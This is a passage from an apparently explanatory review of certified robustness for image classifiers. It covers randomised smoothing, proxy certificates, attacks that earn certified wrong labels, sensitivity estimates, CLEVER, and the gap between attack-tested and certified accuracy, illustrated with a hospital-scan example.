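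Cohen and colleagues also prove that the radius is tight, meaning that for any longer perturbation, some base model with the same vote shares at x would change its smoothed answer. If the base model is linear with two classes, the formula gives the true radius. For instance, the four-pixel "cat" image lies exactly 0.10 from the decision boundary. With σ = 0.1, the base model labels about 84% of the image's noisy copies "cat", and the formula gives 0.1 × 1 = 0.10. For a neural network, the true radius may be larger, but vote shares alone are not enough to prove it.

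### The certification algorithm

Nobody can calculate p exactly for a neural network, so the algorithm estimates it by sampling.

1. Run the base model on a small number of noisy copies, and take the most common answer as the candidate. Cohen and colleagues used 100 copies.
2. Run it on a much larger set of fresh copies, typically 100,000, and count the votes for the candidate.
3. Compute a lower confidence limit for the candidate's true share. With an error rate of 0.001, the limit is no higher than the true share in at least 99.9% of runs.
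4. If the limit is above one half, return the candidate and the radius σ × Φ⁻¹(limit). Otherwise, abstain.

The algorithm counts votes on new noisy copies of the input because the class that wins a small sample tends to have a larger share of the votes in that sample than its true share. It then treats all votes for other classes as votes for a single rival, which keeps the bound valid but can make the certified radius smaller.

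Suppose σ is 0.5 and 99,000 of the 100,000 noisy copies of the doctor's scan receive the rare diagnosis. The lower limit is about 0.989, and Φ⁻¹(0.989) is about 2.29, so the certified radius is 0.5 × 2.29 = 1.145. A perturbation with an L2 length of 1 could turn one pixel value from black to white or change a thousand pixel values by 8/255 each. Other vote counts give the following results.

| Votes out of 100,000 | Lower limit on the share | Certified L2 radius |
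|---|---|---|
| 50,300 | 0.498 | none (abstains) |
| 60,000 | 0.595 | 0.120 |
| 90,000 | 0.897 | 0.632 |
| 99,000 | 0.989 | 1.145 |
| 100,000 | 0.99993 | 1.906 |

The vote in the last row is unanimous, but the radius is still limited because a finite sample cannot show that the true share is exactly 1. The sample may have missed a rare dissenting vote. After n unanimous votes, the lower limit on the share is 0.001^(1/n), so 100,000 votes can certify a radius of at most about 3.8σ. This maximum applies even to the classifier that answers "cat" to everything, whose true radius is infinite. A million votes would raise the maximum only to about 4.35σ.

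Certifying a larger radius requires more noise, and noise hides what is in the picture. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues' smoothed model classified 67% of unaltered images correctly with σ = 0.25, but only 44% with σ = 1. Their best certified accuracy was 49% at a radius of 0.5 and 12% at a radius of 3. High-resolution images partly offset this problem because they tolerate more noise before their content disappears.

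These results were nevertheless a large advance in 2019. Exact methods had not gone beyond networks with about 100,000 units, and only smoothing had produced certificates for full-size ImageNet images. Cohen and colleagues compared smoothing with a leading relaxation-based method, using the same small network design for both. Smoothing certified more answers at all but the smallest radii. Cohen and colleagues attribute this to the relaxation-based method's training, which pushes many weights to zero.

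Certifying one ImageNet image took 110 seconds. The smoothed model can answer much faster without computing a radius, because a few votes are often enough to identify the winning class. With 100 noisy copies, an answer took 0.15 seconds, and the model abstained on 12% of images because the vote was too close. With 10,000 copies, it abstained on 1%. As with the other certified models, an attacker can exploit abstention, here by moving an input to where the top two classes are nearly tied.

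### The base model and the smoothed model

The theorem concerns only the smoothed model g. The base model's answer to the input itself, f(x), never enters the calculation.

Suppose a base model answers "healthy" for every scan except those in a tiny region around the doctor's scan, where it answers "rare disease". Noise moves almost every copy of the doctor's scan out of that region, so the vote for "healthy" is nearly unanimous and the certified radius is the largest possible. The certificate is valid, but it applies to the noise-averaged model's answer, "healthy", not the base model's fragile answer, "rare disease".

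The base model can be fragile even when it agrees with the smoothed model. It might classify a scan and nearly all its noisy copies as "rare disease", yet classify another scan at an L2 distance of only 0.01 as "healthy". The smoothed model would still have a large certified radius around the original scan.

The votes can easily miss such a weakness because the noisy copies lie far from the input. Gaussian noise on d numbers has a typical length of σ√d. An ImageNet picture of 224 by 224 pixels in three colours has 150,528 numbers, so with σ = 0.5 the noise has a length of about 194. The certified radii are around 1, so practically none of the copies fall inside the certified region.

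A hospital that wants the guarantee therefore has to use the smoothed model's answer. If the smoothed model returns the rare disease with a certified radius of 1.145, then, apart from the one-in-a-thousand error rate, any clean scan within that distance would have led to the same diagnosis. If the hospital keeps using the base model and uses the smoothed one as a second opinion, agreement is reassuring but does not certify the base model's answer. Disagreement does not prove that the finding was an artefact, since the added noise may have hidden a small but real sign of disease.

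### Denoising before classification

The theorem holds for any base model, but most models do badly on noisy images. In *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026) measured how often standard smoothing with σ = 0.5 gave a correct answer on ImageNet that was certified at some radius, however small. It did so for only 0.4% of images with a network trained without noise, compared with 56.5% with a network trained on noisy images. In practice, the early forms of smoothing also needed specially trained networks.

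*Denoised Smoothing* (2020) offered a way around this by putting a denoiser, a second network that removes noise from images, in front of an ordinary classifier and treating the pair as the base model. The classifier then receives images close to the clean ones it was trained on. The denoiser still had to be trained specially for this use.

Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, removed that requirement too. Their denoiser is a publicly available diffusion model, an image generator trained to remove noise of many strengths from pictures. For each noisy copy, they find the diffusion step whose noise level matches σ, rescale the copy for that step, denoise it and pass the result to an existing classifier. The voting and the radius formula stay the same.

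Diffusion models normally generate a picture over hundreds of small steps. Carlini and colleagues use only one, which takes less computation and makes the classifier more accurate. They suggest that the model has all the available information about the original picture at the first step, and that each later step adds fresh noise, which can only destroy some of that information.

The table shows ImageNet results collected by Carlini and colleagues. The first column of figures shows how accurate the model used for radius 0.5 is on unaltered images, and the other columns show certified accuracies.

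| Method | Unaltered images | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1 | Radius 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lecuyer and colleagues | 33.0% | 16.0% | – | – |
| Cohen and colleagues | 67.0% | 49.0% | 37.0% | 12.0% |
| *Denoised Smoothing* | 60.0% | 33.0% | 14.0% | – |
| Carlini and colleagues | 82.8% | 71.1% | 54.3% | 13.1% |

The gain at small radii is large and requires no retraining of the denoiser or the classifier. Part of the gain probably comes from larger models and more training data, which the earlier methods did not have. At a radius of 3, however, the best specially trained model in the comparison reached 23.4% certified accuracy, compared with 13.1% for the off-the-shelf models. The certificate covers the full procedure of adding noise, denoising, classifying and voting.

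### Numerical outputs

Voting works when a model chooses from a list of classes. Many models instead predict numbers, such as the coordinates of another car's path, and smoothed versions usually average the predictions for the noisy copies, which can produce an answer that makes no sense. Suppose a car at a junction will either turn at once or wait. If the model predicts a turn for 60% of the noisy copies and a wait for 40%, the average path has the car partway through the turn, which matches neither prediction.

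In *Clustered Randomized Smoothing for Stochastic Prediction Functions*, Figueiredo, Mathiesen and colleagues (2026) group similar predictions into clusters, discard the most extreme values in each cluster and average the rest. Their method then picks one cluster's average at random, with a probability proportional to the cluster's size, so the car turns in 60% of outputs and waits in 40%.

Numerical answers rarely stay exactly the same when the input changes, so the certificate instead gives a region of outputs, made up of one box per cluster, and a lower bound on the probability that the output lands in that region for any input within r. By the same half-space argument as before, if a single noisy prediction lands in a box with probability p, then after a perturbation of length r that probability is still at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ). A cluster's average is certain to lie in its box if the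 number of predictions outside the box is no larger than the number of values discarded at each extreme. The binomial formula gives the probability of this.

On data from a driving simulator, the clustered predictions were on average 27% closer to the true distribution of paths than those from the best earlier smoothing method. When Figueiredo and colleagues used the method to steer a simulated drone around obstacles, the drone collided 90% less often than with the earlier method. For an unusual numerical output, such a certificate could show that a group of similar predictions persists under small perturbations, but not that the exact number does.

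### Fewer model runs

Most of the computing time in smoothing goes to running the base model tens of thousands of times for each input. Lin and colleagues avoid nearly all of these runs. Their method approximates the network near the input by a linear function to calculate how noise would spread the class scores. It then replaces that spread with a Dirichlet distribution, a simpler distribution over class probabilities, and draws its 100,000 samples from it. On ImageNet this took 10.8 seconds per picture, compared with 123.5 seconds for standard smoothing. Certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5 was 58.2%, versus 45.4% for standard smoothing with a noise-trained network.

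There is good reason to doubt Lin and colleagues' claim that these results are formal guarantees. The confidence limit covers the error from drawing a finite number of samples from the approximation, but not the error in the approximation itself. They prove that the Dirichlet distribution is close to the one it replaces when the spread of scores is small, but their bound contains a constant that they do not calculate, and they do not use the bound to compute the radius.

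Their own figures suggest that the error can be very large. For networks trained without noise on CIFAR-10, also with σ = 0.5, standard smoothing found a certifiable majority for the correct class on 8.4% of images, while the new method estimated such a majority on 85.4%. The two figures would be similar if the new method's estimates matched the votes that real noisy copies produce. The method therefore seems to describe something other than the smoothed model in Cohen and colleagues' theorem, and its radii should not count as certificates for that model.

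A safer way to save time is to keep sampling the real model but stop once the votes are decisive. Lin and colleagues tested a 2024 method by Václav Voráček that does this, using confidence limits designed to stay valid when sampling stops early. The method took 24.9 seconds per ImageNet picture and certified about as many answers as standard smoothing.

### Proxy certificates

Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, cut the certification step to a single model run, and they state openly what they give up. Their proxy certificate is a simple test. It adds noise to the input once, runs the model, and approves the answer if the score of the predicted class is above a threshold. A high score proves nothing about stability at that input. The threshold is set so that false approvals are rare on average:

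P(the attacker changed the answer, and the proxy approved it) ≤ α.

Zargarbashi and colleagues usually set α to 5%. The bound holds for any attacker who moves inputs by at most r and cannot predict the noise.

To calibrate the threshold, they collect a few hundred clean inputs, which need no labels, from the same source as the future ones. They run the full smoothing certificate on each at radius r. If the certificate succeeds on an input, no permitted attack can change the answer, so that input cannot lead to a false approval. They add noise once to each of the remaining inputs and choose the lowest threshold at which the proxy approves few enough of them.

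The limit on these approvals must be lower than 5%, because an attacker can also raise the proxy's chance of approving an input. The half-space argument shows that a perturbation of length r can raise that chance from q to at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(q) + r/σ). With σ = 0.5 and r = 0.14, an average chance of 2.7% on clean inputs could rise to 5% under attack, so the limit is 2.7%. The calibration also adds one hypothetical false approval to account for the next, unseen input. With 500 calibration images, the proxy may approve at most 12 that the full method could not certify, since (12 + 1)/501 is just under 2.7%.

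Zargarbashi and colleagues tested the method at this radius on ImageNet, with a network trained on noisy images. For the full smoothing certificate, they used 2,000 noisy copies, 50 to choose the answer and 1,950 to certify it.

| Method | What the guarantee covers | Answers approved | Model runs to certify | Model runs in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full smoothing | each input | 70.06% | 1,950 | 2,000 |
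| Proxy alone | the average over inputs | 56.11% | 1 | 51 |
| Proxy first, full smoothing if it rejects | the average over inputs | 72.35% | 779 | 829 |

The proxy check takes one model run, but choosing the answer still takes 50. The total number of runs falls by a factor of 39, which is still substantial. The proxy approved correct answers for 48.53% of images, compared with 56.08% for full smoothing. A 2023 Lipschitz method that needs only one run certified 35.0% on a different network, but its guarantee covers each input.

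In 2.29% of cases, the proxy approved an image that full smoothing could not certify. These cases account for the whole difference between 72.35% and 70.06% in the table, so the combined method's higher figure is not evidence of greater robustness. The model's answers on some of these images may still be stable. In tests on CIFAR-10 with an attack designed for smoothed models, false approvals averaged less than 1% at every radius from 0.06 to 0.5.

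The proxy becomes less useful as the radius grows. At a radius of 0.5 on ImageNet, it approved 29.01% of answers, compared with 54.65% for full smoothing. At 0.75 it approved none, because the permitted rate of false approvals on clean inputs falls to about 0.08%, while the one imaginary false approval included in calibration is 0.2% of the 500 calibration images. A larger calibration set would help, as would adding noise to each calibration image thousands of times, though that requires more computation.

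The guarantee also depends on future clean inputs resembling the calibration set, so a hospital that installs a new scanner has to calibrate again. Because the guarantee is an average over inputs and possible calibration sets, it does not bound the risk for one class of scans or for a single diagnosis that a doctor has picked out as surprising.

Zargarbashi and colleagues recommend proxies for tasks that can tolerate a known rate of error, such as checking large datasets or deciding which inputs need the full certificate. But the doctor with one surprising scan has little reason to accept an average guarantee to save time, because Cohen and colleagues' full procedure took less than two minutes per picture on a 2019 graphics card.

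## The case that a certificate cannot tell an altered input from a clean one

Bound propagation, Lipschitz bounds and randomised smoothing all compute a radius from the model and the observed input, without any record of where that input came from. A certificate measures only the distance from the observed input to the nearest input with a different output, and this distance can be large whether or not the observed input has been altered. Cullen and colleagues therefore argue that certificates offer much less security than their name suggests.

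A certificate can rule out adversarial examples near an input, but it cannot show whether the input is itself one. This has been called a paradox of "detection without distinction".

### The first theorem and the constant classifier

Cullen and colleagues' first theorem states that altered inputs can have certificates too. Suppose an attacker changes a clean input x into x′, and this changes the model's output. Unless x′ lies exactly on the decision boundary, every input close enough to x′ gets the same output as x′. The true radius at x′ is therefore greater than zero, and a tight enough certifier will certify part of it.

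A better certifier would not solve this problem. If an attacker edited a healthy patient's scan until it matched, number for number, an untouched scan of someone with the rare disease, every certifier would have to return the same radius for both. Real attackers don't need to go that far, but the example shows that the input doesn't contain the information needed to tell whether it was altered.

Cullen and colleagues' constant classifier outputs 0.75 whatever the input, so any given certification method assigns the same certified radius to every input, including pure noise and images an attacker has altered. If 0.75 is the winning class's average score under noise and 0.25 is the runner-up's, the smoothing formula gives a radius of about 0.67σ. A Lipschitz bound gives the classifier an unlimited radius because its Lipschitz constant is zero.

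The average certified radius, a common measure of progress, can favour a useless classifier that gives every input the same answer. The measure averages the certified radius over a test set, counting wrong answers as zero. Sun, Mao and colleagues (2024) prove in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* that such a classifier can exceed any chosen average if it gets enough noisy copies of each input.

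In their example, two classes are equally common and the noise level σ is 1. One classifier always gives the same answer, so it is right half the time. The other labels 90% of the noisy copies of every input correctly, so its majority vote is always right. With 200 copies per input, the constant classifier has a higher average certified radius than the other, 0.913 compared with 0.909. With the usual 100,000 copies, the averages would be about 1.9 for the constant classifier and 1.3 for the other.

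Sun and colleagues reviewed ten papers that claimed the best results for a new smoothing method, and seven based the claim on average radius alone. The leading training methods also produced networks that did worse on hard inputs than networks trained simply on noisy images. This matters for surprising outputs, because a case of a rare disease may well be a hard input.

Supporters of certification accept that stable answers can be wrong. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on networks with built-in Lipschitz bounds, adds that to certify correctness, a model would need access to the true answer while in use, and that "no current paradigm comes close".

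### Certified images that an attacker had altered

The theorem does not show that attackers can find altered inputs that receive certificates, or that these inputs would look normal. The main evidence on both points comes from Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein (2020), in *Breaking certified defenses*. They altered ordinary photographs, aiming for each to still look like the original but get a wrong label with a large certified radius from the certified classifier. They allowed perturbations larger than that radius.

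They first attacked Cohen and colleagues' smoothed classifiers. On pictures where the classifier did not abstain, the less restricted version of the attack always succeeded, and a more restricted version succeeded 98.5% of the time. The table gives the mean certified radii.

| Images | Noise σ | Natural images | Altered images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
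| CIFAR-10 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| ImageNet | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| ImageNet | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.38 |
| ImageNet | 1.00 | 1.04 | 0.64 |

Ghiasi and colleagues write that their altered images have larger radii on average than natural ones. This is true in five of the seven rows, but on ImageNet at the two higher noise levels the altered images have much smaller radii, perhaps partly because the researchers tried only ten of the 999 possible wrong classes to save computation. The results show that a wrong answer on an altered image can have a certificate of ordinary size, but not that altered images generally look more secure than natural ones.

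Requiring a larger certified radius would not reliably screen out altered images. On CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5, it would mostly remove natural images. On ImageNet at the same noise level, it would help somewhat, but the radii of natural and altered images overlap, with means about one standard deviation apart. If the radii were normally distributed, a minimum of 0.61 would reject about half of the natural images and still accept about one in nine altered ones. An attacker who knew the minimum could also aim to exceed it.

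Including adversarial examples in training did not remove the problem either. Ghiasi and colleagues attacked a smoothed CIFAR-10 classifier trained this way, with σ = 0.5. The mean certified radius for natural images rose from 0.47 to 0.60, but altered images still averaged 0.65.

The problem also affects certificates that are full proofs. Ghiasi and colleagues attacked CIFAR-10 networks trained with CROWN-IBP, which combines interval bounds with linear relaxation. At an L-infinity radius of 8/255, nine small networks gave, on average, correct certified answers to 27.9% of natural images and wrong certified answers to 33.1% of altered ones. For eight larger networks, the figures were 28.8% and 32.7%. The results at 2/255 are unclear because the paper's text gives the attack's success rate as roughly 15%, while its table implies nearly 50%.

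Altered images received certificates less often when the attack aimed only for a wrong label. Such an attack can stop just across the decision boundary, where the true radius is close to zero, so a certifier will usually reject the image. To get a certificate as well, the attacker has to move the image further past the boundary.

That extra distance does not necessarily make the change visible. In *Certified but Fooled! Breaking Certified Defences with Ghost Certificates*, Vo, Haq and colleagues (2025) attacked three certified defences on ImageNet, including one that uses a diffusion model to remove noise. One of their photographs originally had a certified radius of 0.40. Ghiasi and colleagues' attack moved it by 13.28 and produced a wrong answer with a radius of 1.14, while the newer attack moved it by only 4 and produced one with a radius of 1.23. A change of length 4, spread evenly over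 the 150,528 numbers in a standard ImageNet picture, alters each by less than 3/255.

Vo and colleagues found the diffusion-based defence the hardest to fool. They could also make a classifier certify a wrong label of their choice, though this was harder than getting it to certify just any wrong label. *Et Tu Certifications* (Cullen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) showed that published certificates can help an attacker find smaller perturbations that work.

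### How the two theorems fit together

These results seem to contradict Mangal and colleagues' inference-time theorem that a certified input is not an adversarial example. Yet Ghiasi and colleagues and Vo and colleagues say that the certificates on their altered images are correct. The theorem's assumptions about the attacker explain the apparent contradiction.

Without any assumption about the attacker, a sound certificate of radius r establishes that at least one of two things is true:

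- the clean input would have given the same output, or
- the perturbation was larger than r.

Mangal and colleagues add the premise that the perturbation was no larger than r, which rules out the second possibility, so the first must be true. They state this premise in their proof as "our adversary is norm-bounded". The altered photographs are cases of the second possibility. In Vo and colleagues' example, the wrong answer had a certified radius of 1.23, but the attacker had moved the image by 4.

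The certificates do set a minimum for how far the attacker had to move that image. Two certified inputs with different outputs must be at least as far apart as the sum of their radii, which here is 0.40 + 1.23 = 1.63. The attacker moved the image more than twice that distance.

Cullen and colleagues accept that certificates would provide security against an attacker who is known to stay within the radius, but they deny that anyone using a model is entitled to assume this. A certified radius describes the model's behaviour around one input and does not limit what someone with access to the file can do. If the doctor's scan has a certified radius of 1.145, the certificate rules out only tampering that was smaller than 1.145 and also changed the diagnosis.

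The doctor cannot tell from the observed scan alone whether the perturbation was small enough for the certificate to apply. To measure the perturbation, the doctor would need the clean scan, and anyone who had the clean scan could run the model on that instead. The evidence has to come from elsewhere, such as measurements of the scanner's noise or controls on who can edit the file. A hospital can often get such evidence for random noise, because the noise does not depend on the certified radius, but an attacker can find out the radius and exceed it. The critics' argument is therefore much stronger when certificates are used against attackers than when they are used against random noise.

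The theorem also uses "adversarial example" narrowly, to mean an input whose perturbation changed the model's output. The term can also cover any input that someone designed to make the model wrong. A certified input can be an adversarial example in this broader sense even if the attacker stayed within the radius.

In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) tested a network with 87% certified accuracy on MNIST at an L-infinity radius of 0.4. They altered images of digits within that radius, trying to make people read a different digit. The network's labels matched people's on 60% of the images altered by a program, but on only 12% of those the researchers altered by hand. The certificates were valid, but they guaranteed that the network's output would stay the same even when the correct answer had changed.

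A limit of 0.4 is very large, since it lets every pixel change by up to 40% of the range from black to white. It also violates the separation assumption that Mangal and colleagues need for their theorem about accuracy. This kind of failure should be less common with the much smaller radii that researchers can certify on colour photographs.

### False confidence and partial protection

Cullen and colleagues also worry that the word "guaranteed" may mislead people. Someone who hears that a model has certified robustness may conclude that it is secure and take fewer precautions. They compare this to "security theater", measures that make people feel safer without making them much safer.

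Specialists' wording can encourage the mistake of treating a certificate as proof that an input is unaltered. The introduction to *Breaking certified defenses* describes a certificate as "a rigorous guarantee that the input is not adversarially manipulated", although the paper later produces manipulated images that have certificates. Mangal and colleagues state the limit on the attacker in the proof of their theorem but not in the theorem itself.

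Cullen and colleagues argue that the partial protection a certificate offers can do harm if it gives people false confidence. A certificate does rule out every successful attack smaller than its radius, and it forces an attacker who wants a certified wrong answer to make a larger change. But a hospital that trusted its certificates too much might, for example, stop checking who had access to the scans, and so become more exposed to large perturbations than before.

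The reply is correct about the mathematics, but the evidence from ImageNet suggests that this adds little burden for attackers. In Vo and colleagues' example, the certificates required a perturbation of at least 1.63. Spread evenly over the picture, that changes each pixel value by about 1/255, which nobody would notice. A certificate would need a far larger radius to force an attacker to make visible changes.

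Whether false confidence outweighs this modest protection depends on how users behave, which attacks on models cannot reveal. Clearer reporting would reduce the risk in any case. Cullen and colleagues complain that practitioners lack clear criteria for judging certification schemes. A useful first step would be to state with every certificate the norm, the radius and that the input may be either clean or already altered. The doctor would then know that the certificate leaves open whether anyone or anything could have changed the scan by more than 1.145.

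## The case for attack tests and sensitivity estimates instead of bounds

Even people who would accept a certificate's guarantee often cannot get one for the model they want to use. In *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) trained two seven-layer networks of the same design on CIFAR-10. They trained one adversarially, attacking it throughout training and teaching it the right answers for the altered images. It classified 73.55% of unaltered images correctly, but a leading verifier could not certify any of the first ten images at an L-infinity radius of 8/255 within 1,000 seconds each. The other network, trained for certification, reached 35.84% certified accuracy but classified only 53.69% of unaltered images correctly.

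Some researchers conclude that measuring an accurate model is better than proving something about a less accurate one. Attack tests and sensitivity estimates work on almost any network, including those far too large for proofs.

### The gradient and the estimated distance

Local sensitivity analysis looks at a model's behaviour around one input. The gradient of the margin lists how fast the margin changes as each input number changes. If the margin kept changing at that rate, it would reach zero at a distance of

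estimated radius = margin / size of the gradient.

For an L2 limit, the size of the gradient is its ordinary length. For an L-infinity limit, it is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries, because a perturbation can move every input number by the full limit at once. With several classes, a tester computes the estimate for each rival class and takes the smallest. *Does simple trump complex?* (2025) describes a training method that uses the same estimate to move the decision boundary away from the training examples.

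The estimate is exact for a linear classifier. *DeepFool* (2015) explains that such a classifier's boundaries are flat, so the nearest input with a different output lies straight across the closest one. This is why dividing the four-pixel "cat" image's margin by 4 gave its true radius.

For a neural network, the estimate can be better or worse than a certificate. In the two-input network used earlier to illustrate proofs, A's margin is ReLU(x1 + x2) − ReLU(x1 − x2). At (0, 1), the Lipschitz bound certified a radius of only 0.5. The gradient there is (1, 1), so the estimate is 1/√2, or about 0.71, which is the true radius.

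At (0.4, 0.5) the estimate is too high. The second unit outputs zero, so the margin is 0.9, the gradient is again (1, 1), and the estimated radius is 0.64. But once x2 falls below 0.4, the second unit switches on and the margin shrinks twice as fast, reaching zero at (0.4, 0), which is 0.50 away. The Lipschitz bound gives 0.9 / 2 = 0.45, which is lower than the true radius but valid.

For smooth models, *The Signed Geometry of One-Shot Recourse* (2026) gives a limit on the error. Suppose the estimate is d and, throughout the region, the gradient has length at least γ and changes by at most L per unit of distance. Under some further conditions, the error is at most L × d² / (2γ). With d = 0.5, γ = 2 and L = 1, that is about 0.06. But γ and L have to hold everywhere in the region, and showing that they do takes the same kind of proof as a certificate.

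The formula also fails if the gradient is close to zero, and a gradient can be zero right beside a decision boundary. Suppose a model takes one number x, rounds it up to the next tenth and subtracts 0.55. It outputs A if the result is positive and B otherwise. At x = 0.51 the rounded value is 0.6, so the model outputs A with a margin of 0.05. Very small changes to x leave the rounded value at 0.6, so the gradient is zero and the estimated radius is infinite. But at x = 0.50 the rounded value is 0.5 and the output is B, so the true radius is 0.01.

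### How much each input matters overall

Global sensitivity analysis measures how much each input contributes to the variation in a model's output over a whole range of inputs. The usual measure is the Sobol index, named after the mathematician Ilya Sobol. For an output y and an input x_i, the first-order index is

S_i = Var( average of y when x_i is fixed ) / Var(y),

where Var is the variance, a measure of spread. If the four pixels in the toy classifier vary independently and by equal amounts, each accounts for 25% of the variance of the margin.

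First-order indices miss effects that depend on combinations of inputs. If y is the product of two independent inputs, each +1 or −1 with equal probability, fixing either one leaves the average of y at zero, so both first-order indices are zero. Total indices include interactions, and here both are 1.

*Application of Sensitivity Analysis Methods for Studying Neural Network Models* (2025) describes how to estimate these indices for neural networks from random samples. *Sensitivity analysis of image classification models using generalized polynomial chaos* (2025) instead fits a simpler surrogate model and calculates the indices from its coefficients. *Look at the Variance!* (2021) uses the indices to explain the outputs of image models without access to their internals.

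A sensitivity estimate might show a doctor that a diagnosis depends mostly on a label printed in the corner of the scan. A certificate for the same diagnosis could be valid but would not reveal this.

But variance is an average, so it can hide rare, large effects. Suppose x1 and x2 are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the output is x1, plus 1 whenever x2 falls in a certain band of width 0.001. Then x2 accounts for only about 1.2% of the variance, but a tiny change to it can move the output by 1, the full range of x1. Sobol indices are therefore a poor guide to whether a particular output is stable.

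### Searching for the worst perturbation

An attack test searches for a perturbation that changes the output. The standard search starts at the input, or at a random point within the permitted distance of it. It then repeatedly takes a small step in the direction that lowers the margin fastest, and moves the point back within the permitted distance if the step went too far.

An attack test's result can depend on where the search starts. Suppose the L2 limit is 0.55 for the small network at the input (0.4, 0.5). A search that starts at the input lowers x1 and x2 equally and gets stuck at about (0.01, 0.11), on the edge of the permitted region, where the output is still A. A search that starts at (0.6, 0.4) lowers only x2 and crosses the decision boundary at (0.6, 0), which is 0.54 from the original input. Testers therefore use many random starting points.

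The successful search proves that the true radius is at most 0.54, and the Lipschitz certificate proves that it is at least 0.45. The failed search puts no limit on the true radius, but a tester who ran only that search might have reported that the output was stable out to 0.55.

Likewise, over a whole test set, a model's true robust accuracy (its accuracy against the best possible attack) lies between its certified accuracy and its accuracy under attack.

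Even successful attacks usually overstate the true radius somewhat. *DeepFool* introduced an attack that repeatedly applies the linear distance estimate until the output changes. The shortest perturbation would meet the decision boundary at a right angle, but *Revisiting DeepFool* (2023) shows that DeepFool's perturbations often do not.

### CLEVER

The CLEVER score is the best-known attempt to get a lower limit without a proof. *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) proposed it when exact verifiers could handle only very small networks. CLEVER starts from the Lipschitz radius, margin / L, but takes L to be the greatest length of the margin's gradient within a distance R of the input. The radius is therefore valid only up to R. Finding the true L is impractical for a large network, so CLEVER estimates it.

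1. Draw 1,024 random points within distance R of the input, compute the length of the gradient at each, and keep the largest.
2. Repeat this 500 times to collect 500 maxima.
3. Fit a reverse Weibull distribution to the maxima. This is a standard distribution for the largest values in samples, and it has a highest possible value, which becomes the estimate of L.
4. Divide the margin by this estimate. Do the same for each rival class and take the smallest result.

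Weng and colleagues compared the scores with the sizes of adversarial perturbations found by strong attacks on three ImageNet networks. A true lower limit can never be larger than a successful perturbation. The score was larger on at most 4% of images for two of the networks, and on up to 25% for the third, Inception-v3. They point out that the score was only slightly too high in these cases, but it was still not a lower limit. For the other images, the comparison cannot show whether the score was valid.

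Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, objected that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound". His counterexample adds a step before an ordinary network that rounds each pixel value to one of 255 levels. The network works almost exactly as before, since digital images usually come in steps of that size. But its gradient becomes zero at nearly every point, as in the example at x = 0.51, so CLEVER finds only zeros and rates the network as extremely robust.

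The Lipschitz bound does not cover functions that jump, so Goodfellow also considered a version with very steep ramps instead of jumps. The bound then applies, but the random samples almost never land on a ramp. If the ramps took up a ten-millionth of the range of a single input number, all 512,000 samples would miss them about 95% of the time. Ordinary computer rounding errors can accidentally have a similar effect, and you can't tell from the score that this has happened.

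Weng, Zhang and colleagues replied in *On Extensions of CLEVER* (2018) that the score is meant for designers who know how their model works and can therefore treat the rounding step as if it did nothing when computing gradients. They tested this on an ImageNet network by reducing each colour channel from eight bits to three. The average score for a randomly chosen wrong class fell from 0.356 to 0.262, so the rounding no longer made the network look more robust.

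The reply deals with rounding steps the designer knows about, but the estimate is still not a bound. Randomised smoothing also relies on sampling, but its confidence limit holds for any base model. CLEVER has no comparable error rate because its accuracy depends on how well the fitted distribution describes unsampled gradients.

Estimates can still be useful if researchers report them separately from proofs. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) does this for a detector that rejects suspicious images, tested on a CIFAR-10 network with a known Lipschitz constant. At the larger of two attack limits, the detector caught every attack in the test whether it used the known constant or an estimated local one. Using the estimate reduced the share of clean images wrongly rejected from 31.5% to 21.3%, but the formal guarantee then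 covered only 59.0% of the successful adversarial examples.

### The gap between tested and certified accuracy

The table compares models on CIFAR-10 at an L-infinity limit of 8/255. The first row comes from *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), a study of 186 adversarially trained models from a public leaderboard. The other rows come from Melis and colleagues. AutoAttack combines four attacks, one of which doesn't use gradients.

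| Model | Unaltered images | Under AutoAttack | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most robust model in Bunzel's study | 93.6% | 75.28% | – |
| Seven-layer network, adversarially trained | 73.55% | 41.99% | about 0% |
| Seven-layer network, trained for certification | 53.69% | 36.69% | 35.84% |
| SortNet, a special design with a built-in Lipschitz bound | 54.84% | – | 40.39% |

The best accuracy under attack is about 35 percentage points higher than the best certified accuracy in the table. Loose bounds explain little of this gap. For the network trained for certification, accuracy under attack is only 0.85 points above certified accuracy, and its true robust accuracy must lie between the two. Most of the gap comes from differences between the models, including their size and training data. Brau and colleagues report that the leading model in attack tests scored about 74% and was trained on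 300 million computer-generated images.

The complaint about loose bounds is fairer for adversarially trained networks, though the "about 0%" in the table rests on only ten images. AutoAttack succeeds against the network on more than half of all test images, so no verifier could certify those. Li and colleagues note that complete verifiers have certified high robustness for small models whose defences do well in attack tests, which most incomplete verifiers cannot do.

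The loss of accuracy is a stronger objection. In the comparison by Melis and colleagues, a network trained for certification scored almost 20 points lower on unaltered images than an adversarially trained network of the same design. Better training methods have so far helped little at this radius. The benchmark *CTBench* tuned the competing methods equally carefully and found that much of the claimed advantage of recent methods disappeared. With that tuning, plain interval training certifies 35.28% of images, about half a point less than the newest method in the table.

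Adversarial training also lowers accuracy. Bunzel found that 96 adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models were on average 7.6 points less accurate on unaltered images than ordinary models of the same or a similar design. A hospital that chose such a model would still lose some correct diagnoses, although probably far fewer than with a certified one.

### How far to trust a failed attack

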